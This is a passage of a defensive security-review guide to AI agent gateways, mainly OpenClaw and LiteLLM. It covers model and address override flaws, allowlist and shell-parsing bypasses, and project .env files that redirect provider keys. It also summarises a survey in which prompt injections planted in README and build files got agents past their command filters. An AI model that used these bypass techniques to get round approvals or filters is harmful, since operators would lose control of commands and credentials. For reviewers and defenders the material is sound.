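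The reviewer then repeats these checks on `/v1/embeddings` and, if the operator has enabled it, `/v1/responses`. The provider's usage records are the best place to confirm which model ran, because a gateway that silently ignored the header would also return a normal response.

The tester should not send these requests from the gateway's own machine with the gateway password, because OpenClaw lets such requests bypass the proxy and gives the tester full rights.

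### Other headers on the same interface

A caller who can't override the model may still be able to choose another agent by naming it in the `model` field or in the older `x-openclaw-agent-id` header. That agent may have a different model, tools and workspace. If an operator uses named roles to restrict which agents a person may use, the reviewer should request a forbidden agent through both the field and the header.

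The `x-openclaw-session-key` header selects the conversation that a request joins, and OpenClaw has restricted its use in stages. According to the manual for 2026.5.7, the header fully controlled this choice. By 2026.6.9, OpenClaw rejected names reserved for its internal sessions, such as scheduled jobs. As of October 2026, the manual also lists `operator.admin` as a requirement for continuing an incognito conversation this way. That requirement depends on the caller's authority, not the route, so it applies to both proxy users and callers on a gateway without a login.

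The manual states no administrator requirement for ordinary conversations, even though the developers' summary of 2026.6.8 mentioned session overrides as well as model overrides. A reviewer should test whether a caller with write scope can join someone else's session. OpenClaw's maintainers may not consider this a vulnerability, but the owner of the installation should still know if it is possible.

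The `x-openclaw-message-channel` header makes the gateway treat a request as if it came from a particular chat channel when applying channel-specific prompts and policies. If the operator has stricter tool rules for Discord than for Telegram, for example, a caller might be able to choose the looser set. There is no public report of such a flaw, but the header is worth testing because it has the same form as the one that failed.

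### Overriding the provider's address

A request that changes the provider's address is more dangerous than one that changes the model, because it can send the operator's key to an attacker's server. A model override still sends the key to a provider that the operator chose.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway maintained by BerriAI, has had this problem repeatedly. It puts many model providers behind one interface in OpenAI's format and holds the keys for all of them. NVD's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) describes how version 1.38.10 accepted a field called `api_base`, which sets the provider's address, in ordinary chat requests. LiteLLM sent the request to that address with the operator's OpenAI key attached. This flaw is a server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which a caller chooses where the server sends a request.

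CIRCL's *GHSA-g26j-5385-hhw3* (2024) lists LiteLLM version 1.44.8 as the fix. In that version, the developers added a function that rejects `api_base` in the body of a request. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the function checked only the top level of the body. LiteLLM's connection test, which lets a developer check that a model's configuration works, takes `api_base` inside a nested object, so the function did not detect it there.

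The connection test also let a request refer to one of the server's environment variables in place of a key, and LiteLLM would fill in the real value before making the call. This made the first weakness worse. Zenity's researchers reproduced the theft of a key on versions 1.74.0, 1.81.0 and 1.82.0, long after the original fix. Version 1.83.14, from April 2026, rejected the same request because it no longer allowed such references.

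Attackers had noticed the gap. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, Zenity's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received 2,721 requests of this kind from 21 internet addresses. All but 17 targeted the connection test. Sixteen used the chat route that the 2024 fix protected, and most of those tried to reach the service that gives a cloud server its temporary credentials.

These attempts targeted decoys, so they don't show how many real keys attackers stole. Counting them also overstates the number of attackers, since the requests to the connection test all looked like the work of one automated tool. On a real server, the captured request would have worked only if the operator had set no master key or had kept the example key from LiteLLM's documentation.

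A wider version of the flaw became public on 2 September 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), any authenticated LiteLLM user could redirect a call meant for a provider and receive the operator's credentials. The full description in NixOS's *LiteLLM* says the earlier checks did not cover some sensitive fields, or equivalent values placed in nested fields, the request path or form data.

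The affected fields included alternative names for the address, lists of models, fallbacks (the models to try when a call fails) and the name of a stored credential. LiteLLM applied the caller's values but left the operator's key in the outgoing request. The safest rule for any framework that permits address overrides is to remove the operator's key and require a caller who supplies the address to supply the key too.

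The developers fixed the flaw in two release series, with versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. Versions from 1.89.0 up to but not including 1.96.2 are vulnerable, so a rule such as "1.88.6 or later" would wrongly allow them. Version 1.83.14, which stopped the attacks Zenity recorded, also lacks the fix.

The LiteLLM flaw scores 6.5 under CVSS 3.1, below the 7.6 of OpenClaw's model override. Both are rated high for confidentiality impact, and OpenClaw's scores higher only because it is also rated for small losses of integrity and availability. But a stolen provider key works from anywhere until someone replaces it, while OpenClaw's override has to go through the gateway each time, so an operator who runs both has good reason to update LiteLLM first.

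OpenClaw has also had an address override, which the model controlled. According to GitLab's entry GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm, the details of a message action could select a gateway address on the local machine, and OpenClaw then forwarded the action there with the gateway's credentials. An attacker would presumably have needed a program listening on that machine to collect them, which makes the flaw harder to exploit than LiteLLM's. Because the model could set the address, a review of override fields should include the values a model can set in a tool call. Files in a project folder can also change provider addresses, without any request from a caller.

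### Fields that should only narrow access

LiteLLM lets users create virtual keys, which give programs access to the gateway without revealing the provider keys behind it. A field called `allowed_routes` limits which routes each key can reach. The Hacker News (2026) reports that LiteLLM stored whatever list the user supplied without checking it against the user's role. If no other rule allowed a request, the gateway still allowed it when the list covered the route. An ordinary user could therefore include a broad enough entry to create a key that reached administrator routes.

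This flaw, CVE-2026-47101, was the first of three in an exploit chain that the security firm Obsidian rated 9.9. An attacker who completed the chain gained control of the server and of every provider key, prompt and response that passed through it. Version 1.83.14 contains all of BerriAI's fixes.

OpenClaw's scope header has the same purpose as `allowed_routes`. The safe way to handle either field is to start with the rights the caller already holds and remove any that the field doesn't list. A reviewer can test this by listing a right the caller lacks. The framework should either refuse the request or issue a key or session without that right.

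Another LiteLLM flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), let users without administrator rights edit the gateway's configuration through one of its routes. This allowed them to run their own code on the server or replace the administrator's login details. BerriAI fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0 by requiring the administrator role for that route, much as OpenClaw's developers later did for the model header. The only workaround for older versions was to limit who received a key.

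### A checklist for override fields

The reviewer searches the request-handling code for every field and header that can change the model, provider, address, key, agent or session. Four questions apply to each of them:

1. Who may set it? The required scope should match the one for making the same change in the configuration. The reviewer tests the field with the weakest caller who can send an ordinary message, on every route that accepts it, and in every position where the parser will find it, including nested objects and form data.

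2. Which values may it have? A list of permitted models or addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, as it was for OpenClaw's guard on configuration changes. If the operator has denied a person one family of models, the reviewer should check that an override can't select a model from that family. For addresses, a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers gives a second layer of protection if the software's own check fails.

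3. Whose credential goes with the request? To find out, the reviewer can store a dummy key, point the address at a test server and look at what arrives. The answer may also change between versions. Since September 2026, OpenClaw has let people who share a gateway connect their own model accounts, so a test should establish whether an override draws on the caller's account or on the operator's.

4. What does the log record? It should identify the caller and contain the value they asked for, the model and address that the gateway used, and the account that paid, but never the key itself. Refused overrides belong in the log as well. A log of errors alone is not enough, because in Zenity's reproduction LiteLLM reported a successful connection test to the caller after it had sent the key to the attacker's server.

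## Checking the patterns that decide which commands may run

Once the gateway has accepted a request, the model may respond with a call to run a shell command. In the modes that use the exec allowlist, OpenClaw first compares that command with the list. The list works only if the command OpenClaw checks is exactly the command that runs, and in most of the flaws described here, the two differed.

CVE-2026-26325 affected requests to run commands on a node, a machine that executes commands for the gateway. These requests contained the command twice, as a line of text and as a list of separate arguments. According to the software security company Sonatype, OpenClaw could check one version and run the other. Since version 2026.2.14, the gateway has rejected requests in which the two versions don't match, and the node checks them again.

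### What an entry permits

According to OpenClaw's manual, an allowlist entry is usually a pattern for a program's full path. It permits that program with any arguments unless the operator adds an `argPattern` to restrict them, so an entry for `python3` without one permits any Python code. The manual recommends the `strictInlineEval` setting, which still requires approval for code written directly in the command.

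OpenClaw also has a short list of "safe bins", simple text filters that may run without their own entry. The default list contains `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. They may process only text that another command passes to them, and OpenClaw rejects arguments that look like file names. The programs must also come from a trusted folder, by default `/bin` or `/usr/bin`.

OpenClaw can add an entry when a person answers a prompt with "allow always", so the list may include entries that nobody typed. The reviewer should read the list in `exec-approvals.json` on each machine that runs commands, and look first for shells, interpreters and other programs that can start further programs.

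### How a pattern should match a path

Besides `*`, a path pattern can contain `?`, which matches exactly one character. Neither should match a slash, because the slash separates one folder from the next. Suppose an operator keeps a few harmless text tools in `/opt/tools` on a Linux machine:

| Pattern | Program | Should it match? |
|---|---|---|
| `/opt/tools/*` | `/opt/tools/count` | Yes |
| `/opt/tools/*` | `/opt/tools/old/count` | No, the program is in a subfolder |
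| `/opt/tools/word?count` | `/opt/tools/word-count` | Yes |
| `/opt/tools/word?count` | `/opt/tools/word/count` | No, `?` would have to match a slash |
| `/opt/tools/count` | `/opt/tools/Count` | No, these can be two different files |

An operator who lists a folder has decided to trust the programs in it. Other people may be able to write to its subfolders, so a pattern that also matches programs there can allow ones the operator has never seen. Many tools offer a separate wildcard, `**`, for operators who want to include subfolders.

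Letter case matters for a similar reason. Linux normally treats `count` and `Count` as different files, while Windows and most Macs treat them as the same file. The comparison should follow the case rule of the file system that holds the program.

The text of a path doesn't always show where it leads. A path can enter `/opt/tools` and then go back up to a parent folder, or it can pass through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A bare name such as `count` could refer to any of several files, depending on `PATH`, the list of folders that the system searches for programs. The framework therefore has to find the file the command refers to, compare its full path with the pattern, and then run that same file. OpenClaw's macOS check compared only the name, so an entry for `echo` also allowed a different file with that name.

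To test these rules, a reviewer can create a small script at each path in the table and have each script print only its own location. The reviewer then adds one pattern at a time and, after each addition, tries to run every script, including through a symbolic link that leads out of the folder.

### The two flaws in OpenClaw's pattern matching

OpenClaw versions up to 2026.3.8 would have given the wrong answer for the last two rows of the table. OSV's *GHSA-f8r2-vg7x-gh8m* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32973, describes two mistakes in the function `matchesExecAllowlistPattern`, which converted both the pattern and the path to lowercase before comparing them and let `?` match a slash. The developers corrected both mistakes in version 2026.3.11 and added regression tests for each. The advisory scores the flaw at 6.9, while OSV's *CVE-2026-32973* (2026) gives 8.8.

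An attacker could use this flaw only if a suitable program existed at a path that the pattern wrongly matched. There may be no such program on a machine where only an administrator can write near the listed programs. The risk is greater if the pattern covers part of the workspace, because an attacker might get the agent to create the program there first. Keeping listed programs in folders that the agent can't write to limits the harm from this flaw and from similar undiscovered ones.

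Much less is known about the other flaw, CVE-2026-62229, which version 2026.5.18 fixed. According to the two-sentence description in NVD's *CVE-2026-62229 Detail* (2026), lower-trust callers could exceed their authorization by using paths that "traverse the allowlist glob patterns." The record classifies the flaw as path traversal and scores it 7.7. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18 Authorization Bypass via Glob Matching* adds only credits to zsxsoft and Keen Security Lab.

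The description doesn't name the function, wildcard or operating systems involved. It limits the flaw to installations where "the affected feature is enabled", presumably meaning the allowlist itself. The severity rating indicates that an attack needs some special condition, which the record doesn't specify. The record also doesn't show whether the March repair was incomplete or the developers introduced a new mistake later.

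A reviewer who needs these details should compare the pattern-matching code in 2026.5.18 with that in the previous release. Many vulnerability sites publish machine-written explanations of short records like this one, and even a confident account of the mechanism is of little use unless it points to the changed code. The version lists also need checking. OSV's *CVE-2026-62229* (2026) gives the affected range as everything before 2026.5.18, but its list of individual versions omits 2026.5.7 and 2026.5.12.

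### When the shell changes the command after the check

Correct pattern matching doesn't help if something rewrites the command afterwards. Before running a command, a shell such as Bash removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands and expands wildcards into lists of matching files.

OpenClaw's safe bins had a flaw of this kind, GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) also covers. OpenClaw checked the arguments before the shell expanded them. A wildcard passed the check because it didn't look like a file name, and the shell then replaced it with real file names. The safe bins, which were supposed to process only text passed to them, could therefore read files on the host without approval. Installations with default settings were not exposed, because they ran commands in the sandbox. According to Miggo, version 2026.2.14 fixed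 the flaw by putting each argument in single quotes so that the shell treats it as literal text.

Between 22 and 24 February 2026, the developers repaired three more flaws, which Suwansathit and colleagues trace to the assumption that software can identify a command by reading its text:

- In a shell, a backslash at the end of a line joins that line to the next. OpenClaw's parser treated the combination as an ordinary escaped character and could miss a nested command that appeared once the shell had joined the lines. OpenClaw now refuses to analyse commands that contain such a sequence.
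- BusyBox is a single program that contains many small ones, including a shell, and its first argument selects which one runs. If a person chose "allow always" for a BusyBox shell command, OpenClaw saved the path of BusyBox itself, which then permitted any other shell command run through it. The developers wrote a new module that finds the inner program and saves nothing if it can't do so safely.
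- OpenClaw blocked one dangerous option of `sort` by its full name but missed its abbreviations. It now expands each option to its full name before checking it, and rejects any that are unknown or ambiguous.

The `env` program, which starts another program with changed settings, caused a similar problem. One of its options splits text into a new command. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) explains that OpenClaw could identify a harmless program inside the `env` command while the system ran something else. In version 2026.2.23, the developers changed OpenClaw to build the final list of arguments once, then check and run that same list. This repair follows the basic rule more closely than the others because it removes the separate interpretation instead of correcting it.

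Wrappers, as programs like `env` are known, continued to cause problems. In CVE-2026-53848, a later flaw recorded by Corgea, OpenClaw checked only the inner command, although the wrapper also ran and could have effects of its own. GitLab lists a separate flaw on Windows, where OpenClaw passed commands to `cmd.exe`, the Windows command interpreter, without accounting for its special characters.

According to OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m* (2026), the maintainers rated the `env` flaw as medium severity because they consider allowlists safety controls for a trusted operator, so bypassing one doesn't break authentication. They still accept such reports. In a note in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25123 · Npm · Openclaw*, they call another flaw valid even with a single operator, because OpenClaw showed one command for approval and ran a different one.

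### Approvals that outlast what was approved

An approval can also fail when the command's text stays the same but its arguments go unchecked, or when its surroundings change.

An operator can use `argPattern` to allow a program only with certain arguments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026) reports that in versions before 2026.5.12, gateways on Linux and macOS ignored this restriction and checked only that the program path matched. A reviewer can find this kind of omission by running a listed program with an argument the pattern excludes, on every operating system the installation uses.

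Environment variables can change what an approved command does. For example, some tell Git which helper program to start, so a request could use an allowed Git command to run something else. OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* records this flaw and its fix in version 2026.3.7. OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026) describes another flaw, fixed in version 2026.4.2. OpenClaw processed the names of these variables differently at approval and at execution, so the approval could leave some of them out.

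According to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), OpenClaw also didn't tie an approval to one node, so someone could reuse it on another node of the same gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026) describes a later flaw, GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m, that let lower-trust callers exceed their permissions by "using different gateway and node environments". Version 2026.6.5 fixed it. It's unclear from the record whether "environments" means environment variables or some wider difference between the machines.

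Another weakness is that somebody could rewrite a script after a person approves it but before it runs. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes how the developers addressed this on 7 March 2026 by recording the contents of approved scripts. The next day they found that the fix didn't cover scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and they completed it on 9 March.

The folder or program a command uses can also change after approval. In Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), an attacker could redirect a symbolic link after approval so that the command ran in a different folder. In GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026), a change to the search path could make an approved name refer to a different program.

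According to its manual, OpenClaw now ties an approval for an interpreter to the exact arguments, working folder and environment, and where possible to the contents of a single script. If OpenClaw can't identify that script, it refuses to run the command based on an approval. To test this, the reviewer approves a harmless script, changes one of these details before the script runs, and checks that OpenClaw refuses to run it.

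The person approving a command also has to see all of it. Miggo describes a flaw that made OpenClaw cut off very long commands in the approval view, so an approver could agree to a harmless beginning without seeing the rest. A tester can check for this by submitting a long command that ends in a recognisable but harmless word and looking for that word in the approval view. The approval list also needs protection, since an attacker with a stolen gateway token could previously rewrite it.

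### The GuardFall survey

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, tested whether other open-source agents have similar gaps. Adversa AI first found a way past the command filter in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. It then examined ten other popular coding and computer-use agents, not including OpenClaw.

For each agent, the researchers found the code that checks commands and sent test cases directly to it. The cases covered five techniques:

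- using quotation marks to break up a program's name;
- using variables in place of spaces;
- producing a program's name with a nested command;
- decoding hidden text and passing it to a shell;
- using ordinary programs with options that make them destructive.

They then attacked the running agents with hostile instructions in material such as README files, build files and MCP servers. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A marker file showed whether a harmful command had reached the machine.

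Adversa AI concluded that ten of the eleven agents left the path to the shell exploitable, but the ten differ considerably:

| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Patterns applied to the command's text | All five techniques worked on Hermes; 16 of 16 cases passed on opencode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
| Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Patterns applied after splitting the command into parts | 2 of 13 cases passed on Cline and 4 of 18 on Roo Code |
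| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Human approval, with no filter by default | No protection once automatic execution is on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container | Protected by default, but not in local mode |

Only the five agents in the first two rows had a filter that the researchers bypassed. The other five were exploitable because someone could switch off their human approval or container. In Aider, a configuration file in a malicious project could switch on automatic testing and supply the command to run. These settings are a different problem from parsing a command incorrectly, but they are still a risk, especially in automated build systems, where no person is present to approve commands.

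The exception was Continue, a coding assistant. Its checker splits a command into the parts the shell will use and examines nested commands separately. It asks for approval if the command contains variables or passes text to an interpreter, and it always blocks a fixed list of destructive commands. In tests of the checker, none of 21 bypass cases ran without permission. In live tests of the default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. The researchers acknowledge two gaps, involving nested commands inside quoted arguments and less common destructive options.

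The result was much worse when they ran Continue's command-line version with `--auto`, which skips most prompts. Eighteen of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and two changed the marker file. The survey counts OpenHands and SWE-agent as exploitable because a documented setting turns off their protection, and by that standard Continue would be exploitable too. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Continue blocked every bypass, which overstates the result because in many cases Continue only asked a person to decide.

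Adversa AI sells security services for AI systems, so it benefits from attention to a widespread flaw, and its results don't fully support the word "universal" in the report's subtitle. But the researchers published their test cases, reported failed attempts and stated the conditions an attack needs. The direct tests of the five filters are the most convincing part because they don't depend on a model's behaviour. The live attacks used one model on one kind of Mac, and success depended partly on wording. Claude refused direct requests to run destructive commands but produced the same commands when they appeared to be part of routine work.

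The results also don't apply directly to an allowlist. Hermes, for example, used a denylist of 30 patterns, and a disguised command passed because it matched none of them. With an allowlist, a command that matches nothing needs approval, so an attacker has to make a harmful command look like a permitted one. This is harder, but OpenClaw's advisories show that researchers have done it repeatedly.

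### Choosing a remedy

Better parsing is the usual first response, and it lets developers keep the convenience of a full shell. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's checker in two days. OpenClaw's history suggests that keeping such a checker correct takes much longer, since its developers had to account for line breaks, BusyBox, abbreviated options, several wrappers and a separate Windows interpreter. The parser must also parse each command the same way as the shell that runs it.

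Parsing a command can't reveal what a permitted program will do. In Adversa AI's attack on Plandex, the agent ran `make test`, an ordinary command for running a project's tests. The project's build file contained an instruction to delete the user's cloud credentials. Nothing in the command was disguised, so even a perfect parser would have had no reason to stop it.

A framework can avoid much of the parsing by running programs without a shell. It gives the operating system the program's path and a list of arguments, and the system passes them on unchanged. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest this for allowlisted commands. Running them without a shell would have prevented the wildcard flaw in the safe bins and the line-continuation flaw, because no shell would have rewritten the text. It wouldn't have prevented the flaws involving BusyBox, `env` or abbreviated options, since the programs themselves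 interpret the arguments. The agent would also lose pipes and chained commands unless the framework provided them another way.

If an agent needs a shell, the framework can refuse any command it can't analyse with confidence. OpenClaw now rejects nested commands in allowlist mode, even inside double quotes, and doesn't support redirecting output to files. Refusing these commands protects against constructs the developers never anticipated, but it also blocks or interrupts legitimate work. For example, Continue asks for approval of a command that creates a folder named after the current month, because the date comes from a nested command. People who see too many such prompts may start approving them without reading them, or turn them off.

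Isolation limits the damage when a check fails. When Adversa AI's researchers had SWE-agent delete everything inside its container, the marker file on the host was unchanged. A container doesn't protect the files and credentials that the operator makes available inside it, or prevent the agent from sending them elsewhere if it has network access. Both container-based agents in the survey also have a documented setting that turns isolation off.

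Adversa AI recommends that people who run agents directly on their own machines point the `HOME` variable at an empty folder, so that programs don't find the user's keys in their usual place. This is easy to do, but it doesn't change file permissions, so a command that gives the full path to a key can still read it. Running the agent under a separate operating system account without access to those files gives stronger protection.

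OpenClaw's maintainers have become more explicit about the limits of their checks. In January 2026, the manual compared approvals to a safety interlock. The June advisory for the `argPattern` flaw calls approvals "best-effort guardrails" that don't try to model every interpreter, script or shell feature.

A short allowlist of simple programs, run without a shell where possible, may be enough to catch mistakes by an agent that reads only its owner's files. An agent that reads material from strangers should also run in a container or under a restricted account. If it builds or tests a stranger's project, isolation has to provide most of the protection, because the allowlist can restrict which build program runs but not the instructions that program takes from the project.

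## Checking what a project's environment file can change

A stranger's project can affect an agent before the agent runs any command, because some frameworks read settings from the folder they start in. Many projects keep a .env file there for their own settings, such as the address of a test database. OpenClaw loads that file too, and until March 2026 it treated the contents as if the operator had written them.

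### Which source wins

OpenClaw takes environment variables from five sources, in this order:

1. the environment its process already has from the shell or service that started it;
2. the .env file in the current folder;
3. the operator's own .env file, normally `~/.openclaw/.env`;
4. the `env` block in OpenClaw's configuration file;
5. the operator's login shell, if the operator has turned that import on.

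OpenClaw uses the first value it finds for each variable, with a few exceptions for background services. It checks the process environment first, and it checks the project's file before the operator's own .env file, where it recommends keeping provider keys. Without further protection, a project could therefore replace a key stored in the operator's .env file, but not one set in the process environment.

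Keeping keys in the process environment solves only part of the problem, because the order of precedence protects only settings that already have a value. Most operators never set a provider's address, since the software has a default. A project's file could therefore set that address, no matter where the operator keeps the key.

An older edition of OpenClaw's manual lists the same five sources in the same order, but doesn't warn about the project's environment file. OpenClaw now discards certain entries from that file before applying the order, so the protection depends on which entries it discards.

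An installation is exposed only if someone starts OpenClaw in a folder whose .env file an attacker can write. A developer who opens a different repository each day does this often, while a gateway running as a background service may always start in the same folder. Inspecting a project once, after downloading it, isn't enough, because OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* notes that tools sometimes write these files. An agent acting on a prompt injection might create one that takes effect at the next start.

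### How a changed address gives away a key

MiniMax is a model provider, and the variable `MINIMAX_API_HOST` told OpenClaw which server to contact for some MiniMax requests. GCVE's *GHSA-H2VW-PH2C-JVWF* (2026) describes how a project's .env file could redirect those requests. An attack would go as follows:

1. The operator stores a genuine MiniMax key in their own .env file and leaves the address at its default.
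2. The operator downloads a project whose .env file sets the address to a stranger's server, and starts OpenClaw in that folder.
3. OpenClaw takes the key from the operator's file and the address from the project's file.
4. At the next affected request, OpenClaw puts the key in the `Authorization` header as usual and sends it to the stranger's server.
5. The stranger copies the key. The server can also pass the request on to MiniMax and return the answer, in which case the agent keeps working and the operator sees nothing unusual.

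HTTPS doesn't prevent this because it only protects the request on its way to the chosen server, which here belongs to the attacker.

The stranger also receives the request's contents and controls the reply. If the redirected service is the agent's main language model, the reply can contain tool calls, which the framework will treat as the model's own. Under OpenClaw's default command policy, a false provider could presumably use these calls to run commands on the operator's machine. The MiniMax advisory rates only a loss of confidentiality, perhaps because the setting affected just one part of OpenClaw's MiniMax code.

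If the project's file instead sets `GEMINI_API_KEY` to a key from the stranger's own Google account, the operator's key stays secret and the requests still go to Google. But they run under the stranger's account, so the operator might first notice the change from an unusually low bill. The stranger may be able to read the requests if Google keeps records that account holders can see, and any agreement the operator has with Google about handling data no longer covers them. The stranger can also stop the agent by cancelling the key.

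### The series of OpenClaw repairs

OpenClaw's developers fixed eight flaws of this kind between versions 2026.3.28 and 2026.5.28.

| Fixed in | Flaw | What a project's .env file could change |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.28 | CVE-2026-41294 | Runtime configuration and security settings in general |
| 2026.3.31 | CVE-2026-41396 | The folder of bundled plugins |
| 2026.4.9 | CVE-2026-43531 | Update sources, gateway address, browser program and others |
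| 2026.4.20 | CVE-2026-44114 | Further `OPENCLAW_` settings, such as the source code folder |
| 2026.4.20 | CVE-2026-44992 | The MiniMax address |
| 2026.4.22 | CVE-2026-45003 | Addresses of chat connectors |
| 2026.5.2 | CVE-2026-53858 | The folder from which OpenClaw loads its dependencies |
| 2026.5.28 | CVE-2026-59261 | Provider credentials |

The first fix added a filter that removed untrusted entries before startup, according to OSV's *GHSA-8rh7-6779-cjqq* (2026). The filter missed `OPENCLAW_BUNDLED_PLUGINS_DIR`, which sets the folder where OpenClaw looks for its bundled plugins. Because plugins run inside the gateway's process, an attacker who pointed this variable at a folder in the project could run code with all the gateway's rights.

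The developers later closed that gap in version 2026.3.31. In GCVE's *GHSA-QCJ9-WWGW-6GM8* (2026), the maintainers rate the flaw as high and reject a critical rating because an attacker still has to get a hostile workspace loaded. The first flaw has the same requirement but a critical score of 9.6.

OSV's *GHSA-7wv4-cc7p-jhxc* (2026) reports that a project could still change where OpenClaw looked for updates, which gateway it contacted, how it found ClawHub and which program it started as a browser. According to Miggo, the developers fixed this in version 2026.4.9 by adding individual variable names and some narrower prefixes, such as `OPENCLAW_UPDATE_`, to the filter's blocklists.

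Those additions did not include `OPENCLAW_GIT_DIR`, the location of the source code that development updates use. GCVE's *GHSA-HXVM-XJVF-93F3* (2026) records that the developers blocked every name beginning with `OPENCLAW_` in version 2026.4.20. The advisory for the previous fix recommended 2026.4.9 or newer and named 2026.4.14 as the latest release, so an operator who followed it would still have had this flaw.

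Blocking the whole prefix also covers controls that the developers add later, if their names start with it. The other four flaws all involved names without the prefix.

Version 2026.4.5 introduced the MiniMax flaw, which was still present in 2026.4.9, the release that repaired the runtime controls. In 2026.4.20, the developers blocked the variable and stopped the affected code from taking its address from the environment. The second change is more durable because the variable can't redirect anything if the code never reads it.

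Chat connectors had the same weakness. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41218 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes how a project's environment file could redirect traffic for Matrix, Mattermost, IRC and Synology. Version 2026.4.22 blocked the variables that allowed this, the variants that Matrix uses for separate accounts, and general name patterns for variables that set a base address or API host. Positive Technologies rates the loss of confidentiality as none, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45003* (2026) rates it as high. The higher rating seems more plausible, because the redirected traffic would probably include private messages and the connector's login.

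The general forms didn't cover `STATE_DIRECTORY`. OSV's *CVE-2026-53858* explains that this variable could make OpenClaw load runtime dependencies, the code libraries it needs, from an unintended local folder. The name looks harmless, and systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, uses it routinely. A search for names containing "key", "token" or "URL" would have missed it.

The last flaw involved provider credentials. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.28* credits the researcher Harish Kolla and scores the flaw at 8.4, with high ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't name the credentials, so a reviewer has to compare the filter in 2026.5.28 with the one in the previous release to identify them. OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026) says the record became public on 8 July 2026. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-59261*, CISA found no known exploitation and considered the attack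 hard to automate, but rated the technical impact as total.

The severity scores don't reliably show which of these flaws are most dangerous. They range from 4.1 to 9.6 even though all the flaws need the same first step, and the analysts disagreed about whether that step makes the attack local or remote. The flaws scored 4.1 could send a working key or private traffic to an attacker.

### Why the denylist keeps growing

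VulnCheck classifies CVE-2026-59261 as CWE-184, an incomplete denylist, which suggests that OpenClaw already had a list of blocked credentials but left some out. A denylist has to include every dangerous variable, and each new provider adds more.

OpenClaw's current manual lists 107 variables for provider credentials and provider selection, up from 104 in an earlier copy. The developers added five names, for the services Abliteration, Fish Audio and Llama Server, and removed `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Other programs also read those two variables, so a reviewer should check whether a project's environment file can now set them.

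Blocking variables by pattern works only partly, because their names follow no single convention. A rule that blocked everything ending in `_API_KEY` would miss `FAL_KEY`, `HF_TOKEN` and `RUNWAYML_API_SECRET`. For addresses, OpenClaw blocks names ending in `_API_HOST`, `_BASE_URL`, `_ENDPOINT` or `_HOMESERVER`. An earlier edition of its manual lists all of these endings except `_ENDPOINT`. `MATTERMOST_URL` and `IRC_HOST` match none of the four, so the developers have to block them by their full names.

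The developers can reduce this work by generating the list. OpenClaw now also blocks credentials that installed, trusted plugins declare, so the filter covers a properly declared new key without anyone editing a central list. An undeclared variable would still get through, and so might an unusually named variable that changes an address.

Besides keys and addresses, proxy settings and variables that inject code into a language runtime matter. OpenClaw withholds both from certain diagnostic programs it runs, but neither appears in the manual's description of the filter for project files. The filter may cover them as protected runtime controls, but a reviewer should test this.

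### Variables passed to approved commands

A request to run a command can also carry environment variables for that command, and OpenClaw has a separate denylist for these. A gap in that list caused the March flaw, which let such variables change which helper program Git started. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32076 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes another gap, CVE-2026-41332, in which the list omitted `GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR` and `AWS_CONFIG_FILE`.

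`GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR` names a folder whose contents Git copies into each new repository, including any scripts that Git runs later. `AWS_CONFIG_FILE` names the settings file for Amazon's cloud tools, which determines the account they use and can specify a program that supplies the credentials. Someone could therefore approve a familiar `git` or `aws` command that runs an attacker's code or uses an attacker's account. The flaw scores only 4.9 because the analyst rated the attack as difficult and the harm as small, although the advisory mentions untrusted code execution.

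Version 2026.3.28 fixed both this flaw and the first .env flaw. According to OSV's summary of the .env flaw, the project's file bypassed the existing policy on host variables. When a framework has two routes for setting variables, a reviewer therefore needs to compare them, as with two network routes, by checking why any name appears on only one of the two denylists.

OpenClaw instead uses an allowlist for its diagnostic programs. They receive the program search path, the system's startup and account folders, temporary folders, and language and time zone settings, but no provider keys or application tokens. This works because the developers know exactly what those programs need. Commands that the agent runs keep the normal environment, since a project's build might depend on almost any variable.

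### Repository settings in Claude Code

The same problem occurs with other project files. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, reads settings from `.claude/settings.json` inside a repository so that a team can share them. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways to abuse it.

The first used hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as formatting a file after each edit. The researchers defined a hook that opened the calculator when a session started. Claude Code showed its usual prompt about whether to trust the folder, which mentioned running files "with your permission". After they accepted, the calculator opened without further approval, although Claude Code normally required approval before running shell commands. Anthropic responded with a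 more explicit warning. The researchers date the final fix to 26 August 2025, while The Hacker News (2026) places it in version 1.0.87, in September.

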